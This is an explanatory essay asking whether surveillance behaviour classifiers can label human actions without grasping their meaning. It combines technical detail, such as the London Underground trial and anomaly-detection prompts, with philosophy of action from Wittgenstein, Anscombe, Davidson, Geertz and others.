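# Can machine learning systems classify human behaviour without grasping its meaning?

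## What behaviour classifiers do, and the argument against them

A behaviour classifier is a computer system that assigns a recording of people one of a set of labels, such as "running", "fighting" or "normal". Most work on video, and many are used for surveillance. Stations, hospital grounds and factories have too many closed-circuit cameras for staff to watch, so operators use classifiers to pick out the few clips that a person ought to see.

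The labels name things that people do, which philosophers call actions and distinguish from what merely happens to a person or in their body. The idea that intentional human acts, such as protesting an injustice, are of a special sort goes back at least to Plato and Aristotle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*. A bodily movement is a change in the position of the body, described without reference to any purpose. A camera records movements and their surroundings. It is an open question whether a system that learns from such recordings can sort actions correctly without grasping what they mean.

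The people who build these systems have long known of the difficulty. *The meaning of action* (Krüger, Kragic and colleagues, 2007) observes that computer vision researchers often treated action recognition as pattern matching with time as an extra dimension, and that many surveillance applications only separated usual from unusual actions. The survey *Going Deeper into Action Recognition* (2016) defines an action as an elementary interaction with the surroundings "with a meaning", and then calls that meaning the action's category. On this definition, a system that labels an action correctly has also got its meaning right. Another survey, *Human Action Recognition and Prediction* (2018), assumes that people do everything for some purpose, but says that to a machine an action on video is "just an array of pixels".

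### From recording to alert

Each frame of a video is literally an array of pixels, and each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, that run from 0 to 255, as Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*. One frame of 640 by 480 pixels therefore contains 921,600 numbers. Developers usually reduce this data. In *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2025) kept one frame every two seconds from videos shorter than a minute and 32 evenly spaced frames from longer ones, and used no sound. This leaves one frame about every 19 seconds of a ten-minute video, so a wave of the hand can easily fall between two frames.

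Next, people supply the labels. Borodin and colleagues used UCF-Crime, a standard collection of 1,900 surveillance videos. They trained on 1,610 of these, 800 normal and 810 abnormal, and held back 290 for testing. Each video has a single label for its whole length, so the training data don't show when the abnormal event begins or ends.

Developers stage examples of behaviour when real ones are scarce. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's Underground, tested a set of classifiers on the existing cameras at one suburban station from October 2022 to September 2023. According to TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, the team spent many days acting out the behaviour it wanted the system to detect. For example, a staff member fell to the floor at the foot of the stairs, and a police firearms officer stood around the closed station with a machete and a handgun.

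Training then fits a function from the numbers to the labels. Write $x$ for a clip, $y$ for its label (1 for abnormal, 0 for normal) and $f_\theta(x)$ for the score between 0 and 1 that the system gives the clip. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the system's adjustable numbers, of which there may be billions. A training program computes the score for a labelled clip, measures how far it lies from the label, and shifts $\theta$ slightly so as to shrink the gap. A common measure of the gap, added up over all the clips, is

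$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log f_\theta(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\left(1-f_\theta(x_i)\right) \right].$$

No term in this formula represents a purpose. Any surface pattern that goes with the label will lower the total, such as a posture, a speed, an object in the hand or the colour of the wall behind. Nobody writes down what a fight looks like, either. The journalist James O'Malley explains in *Test tube*, an article on the London trial, that developers used to try to describe objects in code but now show a statistical model thousands of pictures.

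The system raises an alert if $f_\theta(x) \geq \tau$, where $f_\theta(x)$ is the score and $\tau$ is a threshold that the developers choose. Borodin and colleagues set $\tau$ at 0.5. A lower value catches more real events but produces more false alarms. Some thresholds are lengths of time. At Willesden Green the system sent an alert when someone sat on a bench for more than ten minutes or stood over the yellow line for more than thirty seconds. TfL based some of these limits on how people had behaved before suicide attempts on its network. Duration triggered these alerts because it was treated as a sign of possible intention.

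Station supervisors received the alerts on a desktop screen or an iPad, with one or more still images. They could mark each alert as valid and needing action, valid but needing no action, or invalid. A person who accepts or rejects individual outputs is a reviewer.

The system was meant to count fare evaders, including people who "tailgate", or follow someone else through a ticket gate. It detected this movement correctly but could not distinguish its purpose, and many of the tailgaters on the way to and from school were children with a parent. The project team marked these alerts as invalid and reconfigured the system to ignore anyone shorter than the gate. The height rule stood in for the judgement that a child walking through with a parent is not evading the fare.

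### Categories written into an instruction

A vision-language model, which is trained on images or video together with text, needs no marked clips for a new task. The developer writes the categories into a prompt and can add another by typing a new line. Benschop and colleagues listed thirteen kinds of crime or accident, plus "normal", and defined each in a line. The model wrote a description $t$ of the clip in at most forty words. A second, text-only model then computed a score $s_j = g(t, \ell_j)$ for how strongly the description implied each label $\ell_j$, and the label with the highest score became the answer.

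A classifier trained from scratch on marked clips learns to connect "robbery" with a video only from the videos that somebody marked as robberies. A vision-language model also draws on many captions and other texts in which people have written about robbery, including its motives. A definition in the prompt may still have no effect. *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection* (Song and Lee, 2026) uses the term "definition blindness" for cases where a system's scores stay the same whichever definition the user supplies. The two methods can also be combined. Borodin and colleagues started with vision-language models, wrote categories into some of their prompts, and then trained the models further on marked clips.

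### Labels that ascribe a purpose

Some labels, such as "running", describe a movement, and a good enough view of the legs is sufficient to tell whether someone is running. In Bobick's *Representation and Recognition of Human Behavior for Perception*, movements are the units that a system can recognise without any knowledge of context, while actions are larger events that typically include interaction with the environment. Surveillance labels mostly describe these larger events, so applying them requires more information than a view of the legs provides.

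In their longer prompts, Borodin and colleagues instruct the model to return 1 if a clip clearly contains any of six categories and 0 otherwise.

| Category | Wording in the prompt | What it requires beyond movement |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse | "non-consensual harming of a vulnerable victim" | The victim has not agreed, and is vulnerable |
| Fighting | "two or more people mutually exchanging violence" | Each side takes part |
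| Car accident | "traffic collision or hit-and-run incident" | Little, for a collision |
| Explosion, fire or arson | "deliberate or accidental ignition causing damage" | Damage, but no particular intention |
| Shooting | "discharge of a firearm toward a target" | Something that the shot is aimed at |
| Riot or crowd violence | "large-scale disorder with property destruction or assault" | The crowd is out of order, and the blows are assaults |

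A hard shove may be abuse or part of a game that both people agreed to play, and because the shove can look the same in both cases, the movement alone may not show whether they consented. "Fighting" depends on how two people's actions relate, which a camera may well capture, but the wording also covers a boxing match that nobody would want to report. The wording of the fire category, by contrast, covers both deliberate and accidental fires, so the model need not tell an arsonist from a man who has dropped a cigarette, though Benschop and colleagues, working with the same collection of videos, defined arson as deliberate.

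Designers therefore have some choice in how much a label implies about a person's purpose. *FineVAU* (2026), a benchmark for systems that interpret surveillance video, defines shoplifting as theft from a shop "while posing as a shopper", which makes pretence part of the definition. The prompt in *MoG-VLM* (2026) lists "inappropriate running" among its signs of suspicious behaviour, combining a description of movement with a judgement about it. Designers also drop distinctions between labels. *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025) merged "assault" and "fighting" into a single class of violence after finding that its models confused neighbouring categories.

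### A raised arm

Suppose a camera shows a woman lifting her right arm above her head and lowering it again. She may be greeting a friend across the street, voting in a meeting, bidding for a painting at an auction, or stretching a stiff shoulder. Each of these is a reading of what she is doing, and Wittgenstein's question of what separates raising one's arm from the arm merely going up applies to all of them. "Her arm went up" is a thin description, true on every reading, while "She bid for the painting" is a thick description, which reports what she did by moving her arm and why. *Interaction and resistance* (2016), a paper on human-computer interaction, takes this contrast from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz and the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle's example was the difference between a wink and a twitch of the eyelid.

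The example is close to what happened in practice. TfL first wanted its cameras at Willesden Green to detect "acts of aggression". It could not, in part because of the training data this would have required, so it changed the trigger to "arms raised", reasoning that people often raise their arms in aggressive situations. O'Malley gives the example of raising hands in surrender, which the victim does rather than the aggressor. TfL then noticed that an employee who felt threatened and could not reach a radio might raise both arms to call for help. The trigger therefore covered attacks, surrenders and calls for help, as well as people who, O'Malley reports, had simply put their arms in the air. It produced 66 alerts, including the staged tests, and there were no reports of workplace violence at the station during the trial. TfL's breakdown lists these alerts as "Arms raised, acts of aggression",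 a label that includes both the movement and its supposed purpose. Under TfL's scheme, a stretch would have counted as a valid alert that needed no action, because the defined movement had occurred.

Other details in an image sometimes show what an action is. In one of the sample images that Benschop and colleagues gave their models, a person has a raised arm, and a muzzle flash identifies the action as a shooting. But models can recognise a movement and still miss the meaning that a robot would need to know. *Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI* (2026), a study of heat-camera footage for robots, reports that models labelled a gesture that meant "stop" as lifting a hand.

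### The argument in six steps

Cases like these can support an argument that applies to the people who check classifiers as well as to the classifiers themselves. The argument is a reconstruction and not any one author's text, though parts of it resemble published claims. *Interaction and resistance* holds that a description of what people do must be thick and cannot be "just the data". Birhane (2021), in *The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity*, contrasts the ambiguity and unpredictability of people with machine learning systems, which she regards as tools for sorting and classifying. *Ways of Going On*, a study of skill in medical practice, separates actions that a person can master only through socialisation from those that can be learned in other ways, and denies that machines can mimic the former. It is about performing actions, so it supports a claim about recognising them only by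 extension.

The steps are these, each with what would defeat it.

1. Bodily movement does not fix what a person is doing. The path of the woman's arm is compatible with a bid and with a stretch. A proof that movement, described finely enough, always settles the action would defeat this.
2. So identical behaviour can be different actions. This would fail if bids, votes, greetings and stretches always differed somewhere in the behaviour itself, for instance in timing or muscle tension.
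3. A learned classifier has only surface patterns. Against this would count good evidence that training on recordings and text can give a system a working model of people's goals and conventions.
4. So it cannot reliably tell such actions apart. If surface patterns in the scene, such as an auctioneer's rostrum, went with the right reading nearly every time, a classifier could be reliable without grasping anything.
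5. A reviewer shown the same recording has no more to go on. A reviewer who knows the place and its customs, and can use that knowledge to choose between readings, would be a counterexample.
6. So human oversight cannot catch the errors. Oversight means all the arrangements by which people monitor a system and can correct, overrule or stop it, which some laws now require, and the step would fail if any of these, such as asking the person concerned or comparing alerts with what happened next, exposed mistakes that a reviewer of clips would miss.

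The argument's claims rest on different kinds of support. The opening claim about movement comes from the philosophy of action, and accepting it doesn't require any view about computers. The claim that classifiers have only surface patterns is about what training produces, and tests can provide evidence for or against it. The claim about reviewers concerns what people know and what their employers let them find out.

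The argument also relies on a step from identical movements to identical recordings. If two clips are numerically identical, $f_\theta$ must give them the same score, however it is trained. But identical movements seldom produce identical clips. A clip of a woman raising her arm in a saleroom will differ from one of a woman raising hers at a bus stop, even if their arms trace the same curve. Whether the argument shows that classifiers are unreliable therefore depends on how often different actions produce recordings with no difference that the system can use.

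## What makes a bodily movement an action

The first step of the argument is that bodily movement does not determine what a person is doing. This idea goes back to a puzzle in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which asks what is left over if we subtract the fact that a man's arm goes up from the fact that he raises it. Something seems to be left over, because an arm can also go up when nobody raises it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sleeper whose arm goes up because someone tickles him.

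In neighbouring remarks, Wittgenstein argues that the remainder can't simply be a feeling of movement. He describes a man in a laboratory who, under an electric current and with his eyes shut, says that he is moving his arm up and down while it stays still. The remainder can't be a wish or an effort either, since people who raise an arm don't first wish that it would go up and don't usually have to try. Wittgenstein offers only a modest suggestion of his own, that people don't wait for their arm to rise when they raise it and aren't surprised when it does.

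Many philosophers have still looked for a remainder. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume found it in desires or acts of will that cause the movement. Zárdai's *Agents in Movement* compares three more recent answers using the example of Sylvia, who raises her arm. On the causal theory, her action is the arm's rising, if the right mental events caused it. On Jennifer Hornsby's theory, her action is a mental event of trying and the arm's rising is only its result, so a video can record the results of actions but not the actions themselves. On theories of agent causation, her action is the causal relation between Sylvia herself and the rising. All of these theories support the first step, because they treat the rising as the same sort of event whether or not anyone raised the arm.

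Zárdai rejects the division of action into a cause and a caused movement, and thinks that Wittgenstein meant to ridicule the search for a mental remainder. In an example he borrows from Rowland Stout, the sea washes away a sandcastle, and the castle's collapse is part of that process rather than a separate event that follows it. Zárdai argues that Sylvia's moving is likewise the exercise of her ability to move, with no inner part that causes an outer part. If so, her raising her arm and a spasm that lifts it differ in kind from the start. But a description of movement, in the sense used here, still can't distinguish them, because it gives only changes in the body's position, and Sylvia's arm could follow the same curve in both cases.

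### The man at the pump

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), also denied that an intentional action has some extra feature when the person performs it. She defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense of a request for the person's reason for acting. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2009) distinguishes this sense from requests for evidence and for causes. If someone says that the cafeteria is serving french fries, "Why?" may be a request for their evidence. If the lights go out, "Why?" is a request for a cause, such as a blown fuse.

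Causes and reasons are harder to separate when the question is about a person. *Anscombe's Intention*, a set of extracts with notes for students from God and the Good Life, includes her example of someone who knocks a cup off a table. Asked why, the person answers that they thought they saw a face at the window and it made them jump. This explains the movement without giving a reason for acting. A killer who answers "He killed my father" also mentions a past event, but that event is a reason for the killing.

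The question does not apply if the person can truthfully answer "I was not aware I was doing that". A single action has many descriptions, and this answer may be true for some of them and false for others. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank is oak, or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are still the same action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally, with the same blow. Philosophers therefore say that an action is intentional "under a description".

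Anscombe also held that people know their own intentional actions without observation. A man usually knows whether his knee is bent without working it out from a tingle in the knee. Similarly, people know what they are writing on a blackboard without looking, though they have to look to know what someone else is writing. In a contrasting case from Speaks, a patient in physical therapy watches in a mirror as a machine moves her arm in circles. She knows her arm is circling only because she sees it, and she isn't doing it intentionally. If she made the same circles herself, she would know about them without the mirror.

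This test has exceptions. Someone trying to make ten carbon copies at once may not know whether he is succeeding until he checks, but if he succeeds, he has made them intentionally. One repair, which Speaks takes from Kieran Setiya, requires only that the person does something, such as pressing hard on the paper, in the belief that he is doing it. Some unintentional movements also pass the test. A dizzy woman may feel her dizziness making her fall, and so know without observation that she is falling and why, though she isn't falling intentionally. Speaks concludes that Anscombe failed to identify all and only the intentional actions. Her claim that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another does not depend on this test.

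Her best-known example shows how such descriptions are related. A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects go unnoticed until they can't be cured. The party chiefs who live in the house with their families control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner has told the man at the pump about the poison, and that he expects better people to take power if the residents die. As the man pumps, his arm casts a shadow that looks like a face from one position, and the pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm. Anscombe asks what this man is doing. The table lists some true descriptions of what he is doing, with answers he might give.

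| Description | Answer to "Why are you doing that?" | Intentional under this description? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving his arm up and down | To work the pump | Yes |
| Working the pump | To fill the cistern | Yes |
| Filling the cistern | To poison the people in the house | Yes |
| Poisoning the people in the house | To bring better people to power | Yes |
| Contracting certain muscles | He was not aware of it | No |
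| Casting a shadow like a face | He was not aware of it | No |
| Beating out a rhythm | He was not aware of it | No |

The first four descriptions run from means to end, in what Anscombe calls the A–D order. Each later description gives an intention with which the man does what the earlier ones describe. He moves his arm to work the pump, and also to poison the household. On her view this is one action under four descriptions. The order is not a series of thoughts, and the man need not go over his plan at every stroke.

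The later descriptions are true partly because of circumstances outside his body, such as the state of the water and the route of the pipe. If nobody had contaminated the source, his muscles could have contracted exactly the same way and he would have poisoned no one. So no description of his arm, however detailed, could show that he is poisoning anyone. This supports the first step without relying on any theory of what goes on in his mind.

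Anscombe then changes only the man's reasons. Suppose he knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job of pumping. If that is true, she says, his answer does not give the kind of reason that would make the poisoning intentional. The movement, the water and the deaths are the same as before, but he is no longer pumping in order to poison anyone. She also asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by stating them, so she does not treat the excuse as automatically true.

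This difference also mattered to her outside philosophy. Wiseman places the writing of *Intention* among the ethical and political disputes of 1956 to 1958, when Anscombe opposed Oxford University's decision to give President Truman an honorary degree. In her pamphlet on the degree, she argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder, and that Truman had done this at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She wrote that a careful attack on a munitions factory need not be murder, even if the attackers are certain it will kill some innocent people.

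### Reasons as causes

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that an explanation like Anscombe's leaves something out unless reasons are also causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the problem with Larry, who wants a haircut and believes that Gus the barber will give him one. Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that he can get one at Gus's. Either desire, together with the matching belief, would make sense of a trip to Gus's, even if Larry went only for the haircut. Davidson's explanation of the difference is that the desire for a haircut and its matching belief caused him to go, while the desire for cream soda did not.

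Philosophers who reject the causal theory need another way to distinguish the reason someone acted on from reasons they had but did not act on. Some appeal to what the person would have done if things had been different. If Mary would have eaten her asparagus even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. On this view, these facts depend on the purpose of the action and don't require a mental cause.

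In 1971 Davidson extended his theory from explanations to actions themselves. He held that an action is a bodily movement that is intentional under some description. This requires that a desire and a belief caused the movement and gave the person's reason for it. Someone who flips a switch may also turn on the light and alert a burglar. These are three descriptions of one event, and the person acts intentionally under the first two. A movement can thus be described in new ways as it has more effects. Davidson concluded that people never do more than move their bodies, and that "the rest is up to nature".

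This is consistent with the first step. If every action is a bodily movement, then a film of the movement is a film of the action, but a person can film an event without being able to tell what sort of event it is. A. I. Melden argued that a desire could not cause an action because the two are logically connected: nobody counts as intentionally signalling a turn unless they want to signal. Davidson replied that nothing counts as sunburn unless the sun caused it, yet the exposure and the burn are separate things. To extend the example, a lamp might leave skin in exactly the same state as the sun would, but that would not be sunburn. Every sunburn is a patch of damaged skin, but it is a sunburn because the sun caused it. Similarly, on Davidson's theory, an arm rising along the same curve can be a vote or a spasm, depending on what caused it to rise.

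Davidson himself found a serious difficulty for the theory. In an example from 1973, a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he does loosen his hold, though he never chose to and did not do it intentionally. As Brewer explains, the climber's belief and desire give him a reason to let go, and his letting go depends on them, but they are not the reason why it happens.

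The climber had a desire and a belief that favoured loosening his hold, and they caused him to loosen it. A simple causal theory would therefore count this as an action, but he did not act. The case shows that for a movement to be an action, the reason must cause it in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what the right way is.

A man shoots at someone and misses badly, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired intentionally, but it seems wrong to say that he killed intentionally. One proposal is that a result is intentional only if it comes about roughly as the person planned, and this man did not plan the stampede.

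That doesn't help with the climber, who was not carrying out a plan when his grip loosened. Some philosophers require the intention to cause the movement immediately, with no attack of nerves in between. Others look for sensitivity to circumstances. A climber who meant to let go would release his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and would change what he was doing if he noticed a safety latch fastening the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber would do neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers have not agreed on a solution, and some doubt that there can be one.

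### Guidance and control

Harry Frankfurt responded in 1978 by looking at what happens while a person acts rather than at what came before. On his view, a person acts when they guide their movement through some mechanism that would correct it if it went off course. The climber's desire caused his hold to loosen but did not guide the loosening.

This approach suits habits. A woman who locks her front door every morning may do it without first thinking about it, but if the key sticks she will jiggle it. On Frankfurt's account, this readiness to adjust makes her movement an action. But the body also makes adjustments that nobody would call actions, such as those that keep digestion going when conditions change. An account based on guidance therefore has to explain when the guidance is the person's own.

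Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, tries to do this. An action, on this theory, is a movement that the mover controls, and a person controls a movement under a description when three conditions hold:

1. The person aims at doing what the description says while doing it. An aim need not be conscious.
2. The success is not an accident. It would also have occurred if conditions had been slightly different, or the movement would have changed to match if the person had aimed at something slightly different.
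3. The aim helps to explain this non-accidental success, and the rest of the explanation lies mostly in the person's own body and mind, or in something outside that the person uses as a means.

Kelley illustrates the second condition with two basketball players. One can make a free throw when she is tired, when the air is cold, and on an indoor or outdoor court. The other can make one only in very particular conditions, but in those she can choose whether to bounce the ball off the backboard or the front rim. Both have control, though of different kinds. Kelley argues that Frankfurt's account covers only the first kind, and it does not require the person to have an aim.

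The third condition deals with digestion. A person who notices their stomach gurgling may aim to digest, and will then succeed, but the aim doesn't explain the digestion. In another of Kelley's cases, you intend to kick your leg, and a mind-reading doctor who wants to fulfil your intention taps your knee with a hammer. Your aim partly explains the kick, since the doctor responded to it, but the doctor controls the kick and you didn't use the doctor to produce it.

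On Kelley's theory, a reflex, such as a jump at a frightening film, is not an action, because it responds directly to a stimulus and involves no aim. Drumming one's fingers is a harder case. Kelley thinks that whether it is an action depends on whether a subconscious aim explains the drumming and whether that aim belongs to the person. For Anscombe, the drumming is intentional if the drummer, when asked "Why?", answers "for no particular reason", but not if the answer is "I didn't know I was". A pianist's precise finger movement in the *Moonlight Sonata* can be an action on Kelley's theory even if the pianist doesn't know what that finger is doing, but it would be a stretch to call the movement intentional under so precise a description.

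Kelley also treats the hired man at the pump differently. Kelley counts a foreseen side effect as one of a person's aims, in a broad sense of "aim", so poisoning the household can be the man's action even if he doesn't do it intentionally. Whether a label such as "poisoning" fits him may therefore depend on which sense the label's designers had in mind.

Kelley even allows the unnerved climber a little control. In Kelley's version of the story, the climber intends to drop his partner and would have become nervous and dropped him in a range of similar circumstances, so the drop was not a fluke. It may still not be an action, because control comes in degrees and he has very little. Those who stress sensitivity judge the case more harshly because they ask whether his hands would have adapted to a sticky rope.

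One objection to Kelley is that whether a movement is an action should depend on what happens, not on what would have happened. A woman still raises her arm, for example, even if a bystander who lets her do it would have stopped her had anything been even slightly different. Kelley replies that the relevant question is what she would have done without the bystander, and adds that if a movement had no support at all from facts about what she would have done, it would be doubtful whether her aim explained it.

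### Constituting an action and being evidence of it

On all of these accounts, a movement's path through space is not enough to make it an action, though they differ on what else is needed. The first step is therefore well supported, but it is easy to infer too much from it.

To say that a movement does not constitute an action is to say that the same movement could occur without that action. It does not follow that the movement is no evidence of the action. Write $m$ for a movement, and $a$ and $b$ for two things that a person might be doing. The movement fails to settle the matter if it is possible under both. It carries no evidence either way only if it is equally likely under both, that is, if

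$$P(m \mid a) = P(m \mid b).$$

Here $P(m \mid a)$ is the probability of the movement given that the person is doing $a$. A single possible case of $m$ without $a$ refutes the claim that $m$ constitutes $a$, but whether $m$ is evidence of $a$ depends on how often $m$ occurs with and without $a$. Suppose that eight in ten climbers who let go on purpose open their fingers smoothly, and that only one in ten who let go because they are unnerved do. A film of fingers opening smoothly would then be eight times as likely if the climber meant to let go than if the climber was unnerved, even though some unnerved climber's fingers may open in exactly the same way.

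Speaks makes a related point in criticising Anscombe. She observed that an onlooker who describes what a person is doing will usually list things the person also intends, often with little chance of error. Speaks objects that if she meant this to show that the nature of intentions depends on actions, she confused how people learn about a thing with what the thing is. Physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but electrons do not depend on the blips. It would be the opposite mistake to conclude that the blips reveal nothing about electrons because electrons are not blips.

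What a recording can reveal depends on what distinguishes an action from a mere movement. On Davidson's theory, the difference is that a desire causes the movement. A camera cannot record the desire, but it can record the movement, and effects are often good evidence of their causes. A doctor who sees red skin with a pale stripe where a strap has been will reasonably diagnose sunburn, although the marks could have another cause. The evidence is just as good on Hornsby's theory, because the movement still results from the trying, even though she holds that the action itself is out of sight.

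If the ingredient is control, it is partly a matter of what would have happened in other conditions, and a film shows only what did happen. A clip of the climber's hand opening smoothly on a dry rope may be little evidence of whether he would have coped with a sticky one. If the rope sticks and he works his fingers loose, the clip is good evidence that he is letting go deliberately. The woman at her front door also gives more evidence of control when her key jams. On this account, recordings of corrections and second attempts are more informative than recordings in which everything goes smoothly.

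For Anscombe, a movement is an action because of its place in an order of reasons, and much of that order can be observed. In her example of a man pumping water, the pipe runs from the pump to the house, and a long enough film might show him checking the level of the cistern. Wittgenstein similarly describes someone in a discussion who opens his mouth, draws a breath and holds it, then lets it out again. Anyone watching will know that he wanted to say something and thought better of it. Wittgenstein adds that an observer would not read the same behaviour this way in a different situation, so its value as evidence depends on the surroundings. His example of the natural expression of an intention is a cat stalking a bird.

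A person can know what they are doing without observing it. An observer lacks this knowledge but can still learn what the person is doing by watching, as people do when they read what someone else is writing on a blackboard. An observer who is present can also ask "Why?". A microphone may pick up the answer if somebody else asks, though the answer may be a lie.

Suppose two men know that the water they are pumping into a house is poisoned. One wants the party chiefs inside dead, and the other is only doing his job. They may move their arms identically, and nobody in the house will fall ill until long after the pumping stops, so a film of the arm alone may well not distinguish them. Adding the earlier conversation with the poisoner wouldn't help, because it would show only that the man knew about the poison, which is true of both. Better evidence might come from how he responds to a change,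 such as whether he keeps pumping after his employer tells him he can go home.

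## How shared rules and practices give behaviour its meaning

A castaway alone on an island can intentionally pump water, but he can't vote, bid at an auction or salute a superior officer, whatever he intends and however he moves his arm. Those acts need other people who treat a raised arm as a vote, a bid or a salute. Several philosophers and social scientists have concluded that the meaning of behaviour depends on a community as well as on the person's mind. If so, an observer has to know more than the person's reasons, but some of what the observer needs to know is publicly observable.

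### Winks and twitches

Geertz (1973) made Gilbert Ryle's example of the wink famous by retelling it for anthropologists in *The Interpretation of Cultures*. Two boys rapidly contract the eyelids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is sending a conspiratorial signal to a friend. The movements are identical, so an observer who recorded only the movements could not tell which boy was winking.

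The winker deliberately sends a particular message to a particular person, using a code that his group shares and without the rest of the company knowing. Contracting his eyelids and winking are a single act, because contracting one's eyelids on purpose is winking where a public code makes the movement a conspiratorial signal. Theories of action such as Anscombe's deal with the intention, but the code is a separate requirement. If a boy who grew up where nobody winks closed one eye in the hope of sharing a secret, his friend would probably think something was wrong with his eye.

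The story continues with a boy who parodies the wink to amuse his friends and may first practise at home in front of a mirror. The original winker may also have been faking, to make outsiders believe in a conspiracy that did not exist. The table lists what each case requires and adds what a recording might pick up.

| What the boy is doing | What this requires besides the movement | What a recording might pick up |
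|---|---|---|
| Twitching | Nothing | More twitches, at odd moments |
| Winking | A friend, a message and a code they share | A glance towards the friend, who may respond |
| Parodying a wink | An earlier wink that he finds clumsy, and friends who see the joke | Exaggeration, a grimace, laughter |
| Rehearsing the parody | A performance that he means to give later | A mirror and no audience |
| Faking a wink | Outsiders to deceive, and no conspiracy | A wink that outsiders can easily see |

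Geertz overstates the similarity between a twitch, a wink and a parody of a wink when he writes that a camera would record the same contraction of the eyelids each time. His parodist winks laboriously and perhaps pulls a face. A long enough recording would contain some trace of what distinguishes most of these acts, but only someone with the right background knowledge could use it. Exaggeration and laughter don't indicate ridicule to a viewer who doesn't know that somebody winked clumsily an hour earlier.

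A thick description of one person's act can depend on facts about somebody else's. If the first winker was faking, then the parodist is mocking a faked wink, and the rehearser is practising a parody of a fake. Yet their eyelids move just as they would if the first wink were real, and their thoughts may be the same too. For Geertz, the job of ethnography, the anthropologist's close study of a community, is to work out the structures of meaning that lie between "rapidly contracting his right eyelids" and a thick description of the same act.

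He admitted that the winks might seem artificial, and added a case from his field notes, an account of events in 1912 that a Moroccan informant gave him in 1968. Robbers from a rebellious tribe had attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen, taken his goods and killed two of his visitors. A traditional trade pact entitled him to several times the value of what he had lost, though the French authorities had officially abolished such pacts. Cohen, an allied sheikh and some armed men captured the robbers' shepherd and took the tribe's sheep. The tribe rode after them ready to fight, but when they saw who had taken the sheep, they agreed to talk and settled on damages of five hundred sheep. When Cohen drove his flock home, the French refused to believe his story, imprisoned him as a spy for the rebels and took the sheep.

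Film of the whole expedition would have shown armed men driving off a flock. Under the pact, this was a way of opening a claim for damages, and the tribe recognised it at once. The French misunderstood it even after Cohen explained it to them. More footage would not have helped them much, since they did not accept the practice that made the seizure a claim.

### Chopping wood and casting votes

In *Definition of Sociology*, the sociologist Max Weber counts behaviour as action when the person attaches a subjective meaning to it. He separates two kinds of understanding that the winking examples combine. Anyone who watches a woodcutter understands by direct observation that he is chopping wood. To understand why, the observer has to place the act in a wider context. Weber calls this explanatory understanding. The woodcutter may be working for a wage, stocking up on his own firewood, enjoying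 himself or working off a fit of rage. Similarly, a man aiming a gun may be under orders in a firing squad, fighting an enemy or taking revenge.

Even direct observation involves more than seeing bodily movement, because someone who had never seen an axe might see only a man swinging a stick. Surveillance labels also require different kinds of understanding. Of those that Borodin and colleagues used, "shooting" requires roughly the first kind and "abuse" a good deal of the second. Weber warned that acts that look alike may have opposite meanings, and that people's conscious motives may hide their real ones even from themselves.

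He set two standards for an explanation of conduct. It must show how the conduct makes sense as something a person would do, and there must be evidence that people usually act that way. A regularity that doesn't make sense in this way remains "an incomprehensible statistical probability", however precisely someone has measured it, and an interpretation without the evidence is only a plausible hypothesis. A classifier that has found a reliable surface pattern still hasn't shown how the behaviour makes sense, and a reviewer with a persuasive story about a clip may lack evidence that people usually act that way.

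For Weber, meaning comes from individuals. In his sociology, a state exists because many people act on the belief that it does. Peter Winch argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that individuals could not attach meaning to their behaviour without shared rules. A man who puts a cross on a piece of paper is voting only if his society elects its government. He must also have some idea of what the mark does. Winch would not say that people had voted if a colonial administration persuaded them to drop marked slips into boxes and they had no concept of choosing a government.

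His deeper reason is that following a rule means being able to get it wrong, which requires a standard that other people could in principle apply. Winch extended the point to whole societies. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog explain in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea* that he thought war becomes unintelligible to anyone who looks only at the physical fighting and leaves out the ideas that belong to it. Pettit (2000), in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, finds Winch persuasive on how to understand individuals but calls the claims about societies "a mixed bunch", none of them well established. The voting example depends only on the modest and hard-to-deny claim that some acts presuppose an institution.

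The philosopher Charles Taylor used this to object to the political science of his day. His *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* defines "brute data" as data whose validity nobody can question by offering another interpretation. Many political scientists hoped to build their subject from such data by counting votes and questionnaire answers and looking for correlations.

Taylor accepts that institutional rules tie some acts closely to unmistakable movements, so that a person who raises a hand at the right moment in a meeting is voting for the motion. Researchers might wonder whether the movement was a reflex, or whether the person knew what it meant, but such doubts are usually artificial, and they can settle them by asking. However, the same vote may mean defending free speech to one member and saving the party's honour to another. Similarly, rioters may want a hearing or revenge for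 a humiliation, or they may be blindly angry. Researchers can ask about this too, but they need some prior understanding of the people involved to know which questions to ask.

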